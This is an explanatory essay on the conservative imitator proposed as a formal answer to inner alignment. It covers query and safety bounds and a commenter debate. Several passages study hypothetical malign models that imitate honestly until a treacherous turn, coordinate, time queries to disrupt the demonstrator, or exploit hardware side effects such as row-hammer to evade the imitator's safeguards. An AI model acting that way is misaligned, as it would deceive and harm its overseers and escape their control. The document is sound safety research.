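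A rough estimate of how many answers it takes to remove a wrong model comes much closer. If the true probability of a yes is 1/3, each answer favours this value over 2/3 by a third of a bit on average, where one bit is a factor of two. The threshold of 10⁻¹⁴ corresponds to 46.5 bits, so removing a model with this one error takes about 140 answers, or 420 for the three clients together. By the same estimate, lowering α to 10⁻²⁸ would only double the number of queries, while s would grow by a factor of 10⁴².

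Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could avoid it. Because α has to be below w, the cubic dependence also makes s grow faster as w shrinks, roughly as 1/w⁴. If α is always a thousandth of w, halving w makes s 16 times larger.

### One wrong model for every occasion

The simulation is easy because each answer counts against many wrong models at once. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case where this fails. An imitator has N hypotheses about a deterministic demonstrator, only one of them true, and faces N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, a different false hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. The decisions therefore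 look alike, because exactly one hypothesis disagrees with the others every time. That hypothesis is the true one only on the decision where the others predict the catastrophic action.

A learner that followed the majority would cause the catastrophe, even though it would make only one error in the whole series and so do very well by the usual standard of counting errors. To be safe, the learner has to query whenever the hypotheses disagree, and until the dangerous decision comes up, each answer eliminates only one hypothesis. With equal prior weights, w is 1/N, so the learner may need about 1/w queries. Christiano thought that the true model's prior weight was probably below 1 in 2 to the power 10¹⁴, which would make 1/w far too many queries to be practical.

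Cohen accepted the example but found it preposterous as a description of real data. If an imitator's first observation is a whole paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one will probably have predicted something else. As long as this continues, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the inverse of the true model's prior weight. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, the competing models must be halved about 1,000 times. Cohen was not sure that this phase would ever end. If it ended, the leading models would all be capable of predicting the demonstrator correctly, but some would err deliberately at chosen moments. The number of further queries would then depend on how much weight those models had compared with the true one.

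Christiano replied that the argument now relied mostly on the early phase, which the theorem does not cover, and that someone should formalise this step. Cohen agreed, but suspected that formalising it might only mean stating the claim in mathematical notation and assuming it.

The 2022 paper proposes using the early phase for pre-training, with the demonstrator making all the choices. The true model's posterior weight at the end of this phase then replaces w. If half of the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the true model's weight. If the models err one at a time, as in Christiano's example, the weight hardly changes. Suppose pre-training raised the weight to ½ in the restaurant simulation, and α were set at 0.0005 to keep the chance of ever losing the true model at 0.1% or less. Then s would be about 8 × 10¹². This is a vast improvement,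 but the theorem would still not limit the queries in a run of 32,768 steps.

### Counting queries when the demonstrator is deterministic

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematics of alignment, sketched an algorithm that would ask less often. She assumes that there are two possible actions, that every hypothesis is deterministic, that a predictor without any malign hypotheses would be safe, and that asking is always safe. The designers must know an upper limit m on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses and a lower limit on w, though Kosoy admits that neither is easy to determine. The algorithm discards every hypothesis whose prior weight is below the lower limit on w.

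At each step, the learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. If one action's total leads by more than m, the learner takes that action, because removing all the malign hypotheses could not change which action leads. It also acts if all the surviving hypotheses predict the same action, and otherwise it queries the demonstrator.

The weights on the two sides of a query differ by at most m. While the total surviving weight is much greater than m, each answer eliminates about half of it, so there can be only about log₂(1/m) such queries. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight at least w, and the total weight left is of order m, so there can be at most about m/w more queries. The total number of queries is therefore of order ln(1/m) + m/w. If m is 10⁻⁶ and w is 10⁻⁹, this is roughly 1,000 queries, compared with a billion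 for 1/w. In Christiano's example, almost all the weight is on bad hypotheses, so m is close to 1 and the count is again about N.

Christiano agreed this settled the question for deterministic demonstrators. For random ones, where a malign model can make many small shifts in probability, he guessed the count would be of order (m/w)², or a million in the same example. Kosoy regarded the extension to random demonstrators as mostly a technical complication. Cohen was less sure, because probabilities that tend to zero can still have an infinite sum, which is how the conservative imitator can keep querying forever.

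### Using similarity to ask less

The count of 1/w assumes no structure among the models. Other learners that ask for help use similarities between models or situations. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents one such learner, RAVIOLI, for environments that restart. RAVIOLI fits a model to the demonstrator's answers so far. In each new situation, it calculates how much any other model still consistent with those answers could differ from the fitted model's prediction. It queries the demonstrator when a difference that large could change which action looks most likely.

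RAVIOLI is designed to take the demonstrator's most likely action every time, to avoid copying occasional slips such as a driver's wrong turn. But when the sales representative chooses between two greetings by a coin toss, neither is the most likely, and RAVIOLI may keep asking after the conservative imitator would have stopped. The bounds for RAVIOLI therefore include a penalty for each time the ideal version of the demonstrator, which always takes the most likely action, reaches a situation where no action is clearly the most likely.

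The number of queries depends on the eluder dimension of the models. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations where, for each situation, some model differs from the true model there but nearly matches it on all the earlier ones. For models that are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is of order d, however many models there are. For an arbitrary list of N models, it can be as high as N − 1. Christiano's bad hypotheses come close to this maximum because each one differs from the true model at a different moment.

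A lower bound in the same paper suggests that the imitator does need many queries. For decisions that each stand alone, Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T models for T decisions. Any learner that makes fewer than √T queries must, in some case, make at least √T more errors than the best predictor. For a million decisions, that is 1,000 queries or 1,000 extra errors. So a better proof for the conservative imitator might remove the powers of α, but it is unlikely to make the worst-case number of queries logarithmic.

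Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity between situations. Each action their learner takes has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes them and can only ask a deterministic demonstrator what to do. The main assumption, local generalisation, is that the demonstrator's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

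This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are points between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action raises the chance of catastrophe by only 0.0025 percentage points on average. But if the learner takes a million steps and makes 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never contain a query, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about one in 75,000, even though the demonstrator would certainly have avoided it. The general theorem is that if the share of steps with queries tends to zero, the probability of catastrophe can tend to 1.

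The paper's positive result requires the class of possible demonstrator policies to be simple enough, by standard measures, to be learnable when errors are not catastrophic. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which keeps errors rare, and occasionally queries the demonstrator at random. It also queries whenever the situation is too far from every earlier query at which the demonstrator took the proposed action, which limits the harm from each error.

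*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to learners that must also collect reward, in settings where actions affect later situations and the environment never resets. It shows that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe under every suitable assignment of safety probabilities also earns nearly as much reward per step as the demonstrator. Earlier results of this kind, including Kosoy's (2019), required a finite number of situations so that the learner could eventually ask about all of them.

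The guarantees compare as follows, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation:

| Learner | Main assumptions | What the theorem limits | Growth of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | True model on a countable list | Distance from the demonstrator's probabilities | At most the cube root of s × T² |
| Kosoy's algorithm | Deterministic demonstrator, known limits on m and w | Influence of malign hypotheses | Order ln(1/m) + m/w in total |
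| RAVIOLI (Sekhari and colleagues) | Restarts, known model class, usually a clear favourite action | Reward lost compared with the ideal demonstrator | With a clear favourite throughout, depends on the eluder dimension and only logarithmically on the number of episodes |
| Catastrophe avoidance (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | Deterministic demonstrator, simple policy class, local generalisation | Extra probability of catastrophe | T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2) |
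| Learning without restarts (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | The same, with next situations that depend only on the current situation and action | Reward lost compared with the demonstrator | T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) |

The two results by Plaut and colleagues need no prior weights, but they weaken as the number of features rises. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the 2024 bounds for a million steps allow 100,000 queries and an extra 1% chance of catastrophe with one feature, and about 720,000 queries and an extra chance of about 50% with ten. The 2025 exponent lowers these query counts to about 32,000 and 530,000. The bounds on catastrophe are also additive, so they would not keep the probability of leaking the client list near 10⁻⁹.

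Experiments in robotics and simulated driving give more encouraging results. Besides the work on ensembles, Cohen and colleagues cite imitators that query when a separate program predicts a large error, or when the most value is at risk. These methods needed few labels and kept losses limited. Hoque and colleagues grouped queries into runs, which interrupted the demonstrator less often but took more queries in total. Because the environments restarted, a failure while the imitator was still learning when to ask affected only one episode.

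## The bound on events the demonstrator rarely causes

The conservative imitator can make an email more likely than the sales representative would, but only to the extent that it queries her. Because its queries become rare, Cohen and colleagues can also bound how much events differ from those she would have caused. Their Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence between the histories the imitator produces and those she would produce, and Theorem 5 bounds the probability of any single event that she would rarely cause.

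Both theorems need a condition that the paper calls fairness. Clients must respond to an email in the same way whoever chose it, and the representative must not change her behaviour because of how often the imitator asks her for help. A client who is ruder to machines breaks this condition, and so does a representative who answers carelessly after many interruptions. If clients respond to the same email differently depending on who chose it, no imitator can make events unfold as they would have with the representative.

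### How the factors multiply

While the true model is in the top set, an email that the representative would send with probability p has a probability of at most (1 + θ)p when the imitator is in charge. The clients' probabilities are the same in both cases, so a history of t steps is more likely under the imitator by a factor of at most

(1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂) … (1 + θₜ).

With a query probability of 1% at every step, this product is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000.

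Such large factors can occur. Suppose the representative warns the client about a security flaw in 2.05% of her emails, at random. The imitator has two equally weighted models, the true one and a rival in which she never sends warnings. The lowest probability that either model assigns to a warning is zero, so the imitator never sends one by itself. It queries her for 2.05% of emails, and she includes a warning in 2.05% of those, so only 0.042% of emails contain a warning.

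If the representative writes 1,000 emails, the probability that no client gets a warning is 0.9795¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in a billion. With the imitator in charge, it is 66%. Each email is then exactly 1.0205 times as likely to have no warning, which is the largest factor the one-step limit allows. Over 1,000 emails, these factors multiply to about 650 million.

The top set works as intended here. The true model stays in it, and the first warning that the representative sends at a query permanently eliminates the rival. But in two thirds of runs, she has sent no such warning by the thousandth email. Pre-training on her emails would usually solve the problem, unless the two models make the same predictions until something new happens, such as the launch of a flawed product.

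So no constant factor of reasonable size can hold for every event. The example also shows that the most exposed events are those in which the imitator never does something. An imitator that takes the lowest probability from several models will take an action too rarely if any one of them rules it out, so a harm that consists of never taking that action can become much more likely.

The one-step limit is more reassuring about harms that take a single action. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the probability that the representative's next email contains the client list is at most 10⁻¹². The imitator can at most double this probability, because θ cannot exceed 1. Over 1,000 emails, the probability of a leak is therefore at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, as long as the true model stays in the top set. This argument fails if she would be much more willing to send the list in some situations, because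 the imitator might get into those situations more often than she does. To allow for this, a general theorem has to compare whole histories.

### The bound on the KL divergence

The imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator to take any action, so each step adds at most ln(1 + θ) to KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator). Since ln(1 + θ) ≤ θ, the divergence over t steps is at most the expected sum of the query probabilities, apart from small corrections. By Theorem 1, this sum is at most the cube root of t²s, where s is the theorem's bound on the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities.

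Theorem 4 states that, given that the true model never leaves the top set,

KL ≤ (t²s)^(1/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

The terms with α/w come from conditioning on the true model staying, and they matter little when α is far below w. The bound grows as t^(2/3), more slowly than t, so the divergence per step tends to zero, though the total does not. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* asked how much training data would bring the divergence down to a chosen level, and Cohen answered that no amount would bring this bound to zero.

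In the security warnings example, each step adds 0.0187 nats to the divergence while both models are in the top set, and the query probability θ is 0.0205. Replacing the divergence by θ therefore loosens the bound only slightly in the worst case. Most of the looseness comes from s. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, s is about 5 × 10¹¹, and Theorem 4 allows a divergence of about 8,100 nats after one step. The one-step limit alone caps this divergence at ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

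A KL bound only weakly limits the imitator's probability of causing a single event. If the demonstrator causes the event with probability q, ln(1/q) has to be about 100 times the divergence for the limit to be 1%.

### The bound on a single event

Theorem 5 gives a better bound by applying the query bound to the event itself. Let B be an event within the first t steps, and let p be the probability, with the imitator in charge, that B happens and the true model never leaves the top set.

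The proof takes all the histories in which both of these things happen and divides each one's probability under the imitator by its product of factors 1 + θ. Going backwards from the last step, each division cancels the most that the imitator could have added at that step. The results therefore add up to at most q. It follows that

p × (average of 1/product over these histories) ≤ q.

This does not finish the proof, because the product may be large in the histories where B happens. Theorem 1 limits the query probabilities only on average over all histories, and those histories may be unusual. For example, B might be a leak that follows a long run of clients who each write in a language new to the imitator. The models may disagree again about each language, so the imitator keeps querying long after it would normally have almost stopped.

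Under the imitator, the expected sum of cubed query probabilities is at most s. Histories in B have probability p, so they contribute p times their own average to this expectation, and their average is therefore at most s/p. If p is 1%, their average can be as large as 100 times s.

Turning cubes into plain query probabilities works as before, with s/p in place of s. Among the histories in B, the query probabilities add up to at most (t²s/p)^(1/3) on average. (The paper's outline of the proof says that this sum grows as t², but its inequality 23 gives t^(2/3). The t² in the theorem appears only when the last step cubes both sides.)

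The reciprocal of the product is a convex function of the query probabilities, so its average is at least its value at their averages. And since 1 + θ is at most e^θ, that value is at least e to the power −(t²s/p)^(1/3). Putting this into the first inequality gives

p ≤ q × exp( (t²s/p)^(1/3) ).

Here p is on both sides. As p rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the largest possible p is the point where they meet. The exact solution uses the Lambert W function, which is defined by W(z)e^W(z) = z. Replacing W by a simpler lower bound gives Theorem 5 as Cohen and colleagues state it:

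p ≤ t²s / ( ln(t²s/(27q)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/q)^(1/3)/3) )³.

For very small q, the right side is roughly t²s divided by the cube of ln(1/q). Such a bound is called polylogarithmic because it shrinks with a power of ln(1/q), not in proportion to q. Lowering the demonstrator's probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would divide the limit by about eight, if it was already informative. The limit from the KL bound would only halve.

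### How rare an event has to be

Setting p to 1 in the last inequality before the theorem shows when the limit is informative at all. It falls below 100% only if

q < exp( −(t²s)^(1/3) ).

With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the cube root of s is 7,958. Over a single step, the theorem is therefore informative only for events to which the demonstrator gives a probability below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁶. Over 1,000 steps, the exponent is 100 times larger. Lowering the limit to 1% makes the exponent about 4.6 times larger again.

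In the travel-agency simulation, Theorem 5's bound is 100% for every event that the demonstrator could cause. With the simulation's values of s and t, the bound is below 100% only for events that the demonstrator causes with a probability below 10 to the power −2.7 × 10¹⁹. But every history that can occur in the simulation has a probability of at least 10 to the power −102,000, because each step has only a few possible outcomes and none of them is very rare.

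A much simpler argument gives more. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double the probability of a history, and so

p ≤ 2^t × q.

If the representative would leak the client list with probability 10⁻⁹, the bound limits the probability of a leak to about one in a million over 10 emails and 0.1% over 20. From 30 emails on, it gives no limit. This is a weak safety guarantee, but it does not depend on s.

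The bound that doubles at every step is tighter until t reaches about 3s, when (t²s)^(1/3) drops below t ln 2. For the values above, that takes 1.5 × 10¹² steps, or about 48,000 years at one email a second. Beyond that point, Theorem 5 improves on doubling only where the limit it gives is above 3s/t. When t = 30s, that means limits above 10%. If t is fixed while q shrinks, the doubling bound shrinks in proportion to q, much faster than the polylogarithmic bound.

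Even a perfect estimate of the query probabilities would not make the argument useful. In the simulation, the imitator made about 487 queries per run, so its query probabilities must have summed to about 487 on average. For that sum, the product of the factors 1 + θ lies between 2⁴⁸⁷ and e⁴⁸⁷, or between about 10¹⁴⁷ and 10²¹¹. The product is this large partly because the one-step limit is loose when the imitator queries nearly every time. At θ = 1, the representative makes every choice herself, so the true factor is 1, but the limit is 2.

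The product also assumes that, at every step, the event requires exactly the actions that the imitator takes too often. In the earlier choice between three emails, the imitator proposed a phone call more often than the demonstrator and sent price lists less often, so some steps raise the probability of an event that requires both kinds of email and others lower it. The missing security warning is so much more likely because each of the 1,000 emails in that event is more likely to come from the imitator than from the demonstrator.

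### When the true model drops out

Theorem 5 says nothing about histories in which the true model leaves the top set. By Theorem 2, these have a total probability of at most α/w, and the event might happen in all of them. The limit on the event's full probability is therefore

P(B) ≤ (the limit on p) + α/w.

In the example with w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the second term is 1%, so the guarantee for the leak cannot fall below 1%, however careful the representative is. A total variation distance of 0.01 would give the same figure. The term does have the advantage of covering the imitator's whole lifetime without growing with t.

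The designers can shrink the term by lowering α, but s contains α⁻³, so the threshold exponent in Theorem 5 is inversely proportional to α. For two actions and w = 0.1, the trade-off looks like this:

| α | Added term α/w | Power of ten that q must be below, 1 step | Power of ten that q must be below, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10% | −346 | −34,600 |
| 10⁻³ | 1% | −3,456 | −346,000 |
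| 10⁻⁵ | 0.01% | −346,000 | −34.6 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | one in a billion | −34.6 billion | −3.46 trillion |

No setting makes the theorem useful for a leak that the representative would cause with probability 10⁻⁹. For the bound to be informative over even one step, s must be below about 8,900. With two actions, this requires α to be at least 0.2, and because w is at most 1, the added term is at least 20%. This minimum is higher with more actions.

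Events that the demonstrator never causes are the exception, because if q is zero, then so is p, however large the product of the factors is. At each step that would complete such an event, the true model gives the required action zero probability, so the imitator won't take it by itself, and the representative won't take it when asked. The full probability of the event is at most α/w. Neither t nor s appears in this limit, so the designers can lower α as far as they like, and the only drawback is more queries. With w = 0.1 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, such an event has a probability of at most one in a billion over the imitator's whole lifetime.

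This is by far the strongest guarantee the conservative imitator offers, and it requires only Theorem 2 and the one-step limit. But it holds only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is exactly zero. If that probability is 10⁻³⁰⁰, the bound doubles with each step, and after about 1,000 steps it allows the event to happen with certainty.

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues later built on this part of the theory but did not use Theorem 5. They restate Theorem 2 as a rule for designers, who choose an acceptable chance of failure δ and set α below δw. They then use the fact that the imitator's probability of taking an action by itself never exceeds the demonstrator's probability of taking it. They write that, among agents that ask for help when uncertain, only this one had been shown to have that property with high probability. They also repeat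 the result about the cubed query probabilities unchanged.

### What the theorem adds to earlier guarantees

Theorem 5 gives impractical numbers, but it covers a setting that earlier theory avoided. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call Heaven or Hell, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help cannot tell which is which. Earlier theory let the agent restart, assumed that it could recover from any error, or judged it only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By the last standard, an agent in Hell still counts as a success, because nothing it does there can improve its reward. Theorem 5 compares whole histories from the first step, so an irreversible mistake counts in full.

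The theorem also needs no upper limit on how bad an outcome can be, because it contains no loss function. It gives a bound for every finite t, whereas Cohen and colleagues describe earlier results for agents in general environments as concerned only with behaviour in the limit. In the abstract, they claim only that the imitator would be relatively "safe" if the unlikely events are dangerous ones, which fits the leak better than the missing warning.

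Later guarantees without restarts use different assumptions and do not tighten this one. For the learner that Plaut and colleagues proposed in 2024, the total extra probability of catastrophe over the whole run tends to zero as the run gets longer, while the bound in Theorem 5 gets worse with every step. They stress that their bound is on the total. If only the average per step were bounded, a catastrophe could still be almost certain in a long enough run.

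Cohen wrote in 2021 that the bounds could probably be made much tighter, and asked for help. In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano asked about a guarantee that a catastrophe is at most 1 + ε times as likely as under the demonstrator, which is the form people often take the theorem to have. Christiano expected the number of queries to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Cohen thought the approach could achieve such a factor but had not proved it. The closest bound at that time included a constant of about 40 and depended on the prior weight of the true model. Cohen was 75% confident that this looseness came from the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

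For events in general, the factor in the bound is large partly because of the algorithm. The representative omits the security warning with probability one in a billion, while the imitator omits it with probability 66%, and a better proof would not change these probabilities. Proving a factor close to 1 would require excluding such omissions or changing how the imitator chooses its actions.

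## The assumptions, and whether the result solves inner alignment

Training searches through many possible models for one that scores well, and some of these models may be planners with aims of their own. Such a planner could predict the sales representative perfectly for years, because good predictions keep it in use, and then send the client list to a competitor when that best serves its aims. Until then, it would score as well as an honest model. Inner alignment, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the problem of ensuring that training does not select a planner like this. They use "mesa-optimizer" for a planner that training has found, and researchers call its sudden change of behaviour a "treacherous turn".

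In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski (2021) describes the problem this way: a powerful search over a rich class of models keeps only those that score very well, and some malign models do, so the search may return one. Demski considers the core of the problem to be the lack of a strong argument that this is unlikely.

Cohen presented the conservative imitator as the basis of such an argument in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It needs five premises:

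1. The true demonstrator model is on the imitator's list (realizability).
2. α is low enough to keep the true model in the top set.
3. The world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it (fairness).
4. The demonstrator is safe and available to answer queries.
5. Real systems learn in a way that is close enough to Bayesian updating.

As long as the true model is in the top set, a malign model that disagrees with it can only make the imitator query the demonstrator. Cohen claimed that this limits what mesa-optimizers could accomplish, but did not claim that they would be easy to eliminate in practice.

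### Is the true model on the list?

A program that models the whole world has trouble with realizability, because the program is part of the world and cannot contain a complete copy of it. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* avoids this difficulty because its imitator models only the demonstrator and can be bigger than the person it imitates.

Demski still finds the assumption unrealistic. An exact model of a person would be one of an enormous number of candidates. Even 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different states each have 10¹⁰⁰ configurations, so an imitator that ran every candidate would need about 10¹⁰⁰ times the processing power of a brain. This objection is mainly about computing power, since the theorem allows infinite lists of candidates. Demski's other objection is more serious for the theorem itself. The world is so complex that no realistic model predicts everything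 correctly, so a malign model will sometimes predict better than the best honest one and may eliminate it.

The proof that the true model stays in the top set relies on the demonstrator's probability for each action cancelling with the model's. If the best honest model is only approximately right, the two probabilities no longer cancel, and the model's weight can fall steadily. Suppose the representative sends one of two emails 60% of the time. The best honest model gives that email 50%, and a malign model gives it 60% until its treacherous turn. The imitator queries her for one email in ten, and each answer lowers the honest model's log weight, relative to the malign one's, by about 0.02 nats on average. If the two start with equal weights and α is 10⁻⁵, the honest model drops out of the top set after about 570 queries, or 5,700 emails. From then on the imitator follows the malign model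 and never queries her again. Lowering α to 10⁻¹⁰ only doubles the time this takes.

Christiano suspected that a practical result would have to do without realizability. Kosoy proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe only the parts of reality that the learner has the computing power to model. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether this would work, and Kosoy said some details were still missing.

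### How low α has to be

Another commenter, Koen Holtman, constructed a case in which α is too high. Ten billion models have equal prior weight, and all except the true one are planners with different goals. Each planner expects the demonstrator to smash the machine with a hammer if it misbehaves, so they all predict the demonstrator's actions exactly until the demonstrator is distracted. Then they all choose to kill the demonstrator.

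The weights are still tied at that moment. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, so if ties are broken at random, the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, every model is in the top set and the imitator queries the demonstrator instead. Cohen answered that models lose their weight once they are wrong. Holtman replied that this comes too late, because a dead demonstrator responds to every later query by doing nothing, and the imitator learns to do nothing too. The imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, but only after the demonstrator has been killed.

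The main dispute was over how large the true model's weight is, since α has to stay below it. Priors that favour simplicity typically halve a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. Christiano assigned significant probability to malign models having at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the weight of the true one. If the models are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits is one part in ten billion. Christiano thought it would be more surprising if the shortest honest model and the shortest treacherous one were closer in length than that.

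Cohen's best guess was that a treacherous model would be more complex than a truthful one, because it has to compute what the demonstrator would do and also when and how to deviate from that.

Christiano objected that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program might generate a long one and then run it. A direct simulation of a person is long, so a treacherous planner that generates the simulation could be shorter. One could try to keep the planner's reasoning and discard its aims, which would leave a short honest model, but Christiano thought the real difficulty was showing that this is always possible. If it is, the designers don't need the conservative imitator, because they can use the simplest model that fits the data. Cohen said that the simplest model would most likely be safe to use, and that work on inner alignment was a precaution in case this was wrong.

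Demski sides with Christiano, and calls it exactly wrong to claim that a mesa-optimizer must be more complex than an honest model. Anything that predicts people well already has to describe goals and planning, so a planner may get these without added complexity. Inserting a short piece of code may also be enough to turn any honest model into a treacherous one. Neither side has a proof, and a difference of 100 bits in a trillion is far too small to settle by intuition.

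### Would malign models coordinate?

The number of queries depends on both the total weight of the malign models and the timing of their errors. Cohen pointed out that stopping a single model with n times the true model's weight takes one query, not n. Christiano replied that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, padding it with useless bits should give about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models that are still shorter than the true one.

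One query would eliminate all these malign models if they erred at the same moment, but not if they took turns, as in Christiano's example of N hypotheses. Cohen expected many to err together, because some moments are much better than others for influencing the world. Spreading out the errors would help the malign models as a group by exhausting the demonstrator, but no single model gains by choosing a worse moment for the sake of the rest. Christiano thought that competent models would spread out for selfish reasons. A moment when the imitator is 99.99% likely to notice the disagreement is a bad time to err, however important the moment is, and a model would do better to err when the imitator is less likely to notice.

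Cohen answered that there is no quiet time, because the imitator queries whenever models in the top set disagree and doesn't have to guess in advance which moments are dangerous. If the true model stays in the top set, any error triggers a query. A malign model can then shift a little probability between actions the demonstrator might take anyway, or wait for other models to trigger so many queries that the demonstrator loses patience and the operators raise α. Cohen doubted that many models would get themselves removed from the top set to bring this about.

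Hubinger asked why malign models would fail to coordinate. Cohen answered that they act once, have no causal contact, and cannot make their cooperation depend on what the others do, so a model that defects still benefits from the others' restraint as much as they do. Hubinger then described a group of models that match the true model perfectly until it has left the top set, and only then act. Another commenter, Ofer, added that malign models might not need to cooperate deliberately, because a model may prefer that another malign model take control if the alternative is a 99.9% chance that the operators end the experiment. Cohen thought few models would reason this way, since a world run by a random malign model would contain almost nothing another would value.

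Theorem 2 settles part of this exchange. A model that makes the same predictions as the true one gains no weight relative to it, so perfect mimicry cannot push the true model out. The chance that the true model ever leaves is at most α/w, however the other models coordinate, and this limit is small when α is far below w. Hubinger's group is therefore likely to succeed only if α was too high from the start or someone raises it later. Coordination can still make the number of queries enormous, which would pressure the operators to raise α. Cohen accepted many queries in total as long as they made up a small share of all steps, and counted a long delay before each attempt as a partial success.

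### When asking is itself dangerous

In the theorem, a query takes no time and changes nothing except who picks the action. Demski regards this assumption as the approach's most serious weakness. Malign models in the top set cannot choose the imitator's actions, but they can influence when it queries the human. They could make a self-driving car query in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or when the human is likely to give a poor answer. Every query also has some effect on the world, and a malign model might time one so that its effect leads to a catastrophe.

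A malign model loses weight by doing this, but slowly. Suppose the representative is equally likely to choose either of two emails, and a malign model assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40% at selected times. Each time, the chance of a query is 10%, and each answer lowers the model's log weight relative to the true model's by about 0.02 nats on average. If the two models start with equal weight and α is 10⁻⁵, the malign model can cause about 560 queries before it drops out. Lowering α would let it cause more.

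Keeping the imitator in a safe setting until it has finished learning would not solve this. Demski notes that if the models can be arbitrary programs, there is no computable limit on how long convergence may take. The imitator might need to ask a question at any point in the future, so its operators must always be able to accommodate one.

Kosoy raised two concerns in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. One was that a person taking an action and a machine taking the same action are physically different events, and a malign model might exploit the difference. The other was that running a model has physical side effects. Demski gives the example of row-hammer attacks, in which a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that it alters the neighbouring ones. A model that can do this doesn't need to affect the imitator's probabilities, so the theorem offers no protection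 against it. The best defence Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them. Cohen agreed that the paper's approach does not deal with such attacks.

### A demonstrator who is safe and available

The bounds compare the imitator with the demonstrator, so they don't make the imitator safe if the demonstrator is reckless. However, the designers don't have to know how safe the demonstrator is. Kosoy had earlier designed learners that delegate to an advisor, and their best guarantees require a known upper limit on how often the advisor takes unsafe actions and a known lower limit on how often it takes the best ones. Cohen's α depends only on a guess about the true model's prior weight, not on a separate guess about each trap the demonstrator might fall into. Kosoy pointed out that the delegating learners have a different aim. They try to perform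 nearly as well as possible, which the advisor does not, and this requires stronger assumptions.

The demonstrator's availability is harder to guarantee when many imitators are running. Christiano asked whether they can safely stop and wait, or whether all the aligned systems might block at once. If a thousand copies of the representative's imitator each query her for 1% of emails, and the queries are independent, she gets about ten each time the copies all write an email. But if her company's software fails, every copy faces the same unfamiliar situation, each copy's models disagree, and she may get a thousand urgent questions at once. Theorem 1 limits the average query rate, which does little to rule out such bursts. Kosoy suggested avoiding the problem by starting with a single AI project, which would work out how to organise the world, instead of asking people to oversee trillions of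 robots.

Adam Shimi, a commenter, argued that an imitator cannot do much better than the person it imitates, so people would have a strong commercial incentive to abandon imitation if another method produced superhuman AI. Iterated distillation and amplification might overcome this limit. In this process, copies of an imitator work together, a new imitator learns to copy the whole team, and the cycle repeats. Shimi worried that errors would build up from round to round. Cohen thought that the bounds for successive rounds could be chained together but agreed that they would grow.

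### Does real learning resemble Bayesian updating?

Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the entire problem away. In practice, engineers train a neural network and hope it does the right thing, and the problem is that they cannot ensure the result is a perfect Bayesian reasoner, or anything else in particular.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Bayesian updating corresponds to the training process, not to the model it produces. Updating selects among models, some of which may be planners, and it can select the wrong one. Shah's example was a model that simulates an alien civilisation whose members realise they are in a simulation, predict well so that the updating will favour them, and eventually carry out a treacherous turn. The conservative imitator prevents this with some probability, which Shah counted as progress on inner alignment. He agreed, however,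 that it mostly doesn't address what makes the problem hard in practice.

Hubinger had misread the setup and partly withdrew the objection, later expressing much more enthusiasm for the research. Hubinger still believed that most of the danger comes from how gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, differs from Bayesian updating. Kosoy called the original objection completely unfair, because even a perfect Bayesian reasoner faces the inner alignment problem, and the poor state of deep learning theory is a separate, broader problem. Hubinger replied that most of the existential risk comes from this broader problem, and wanted the term "inner alignment" to cover it.

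The technical disagreement is about how many models a real training process keeps track of. The conservative imitator has to keep every plausible model and compare them. Gradient descent adjusts one network a little at a time, and Hubinger thinks of it as returning roughly the single model with the highest posterior weight, or the one that is easiest to find. If that model is malign, there is no benign model to compare it with.

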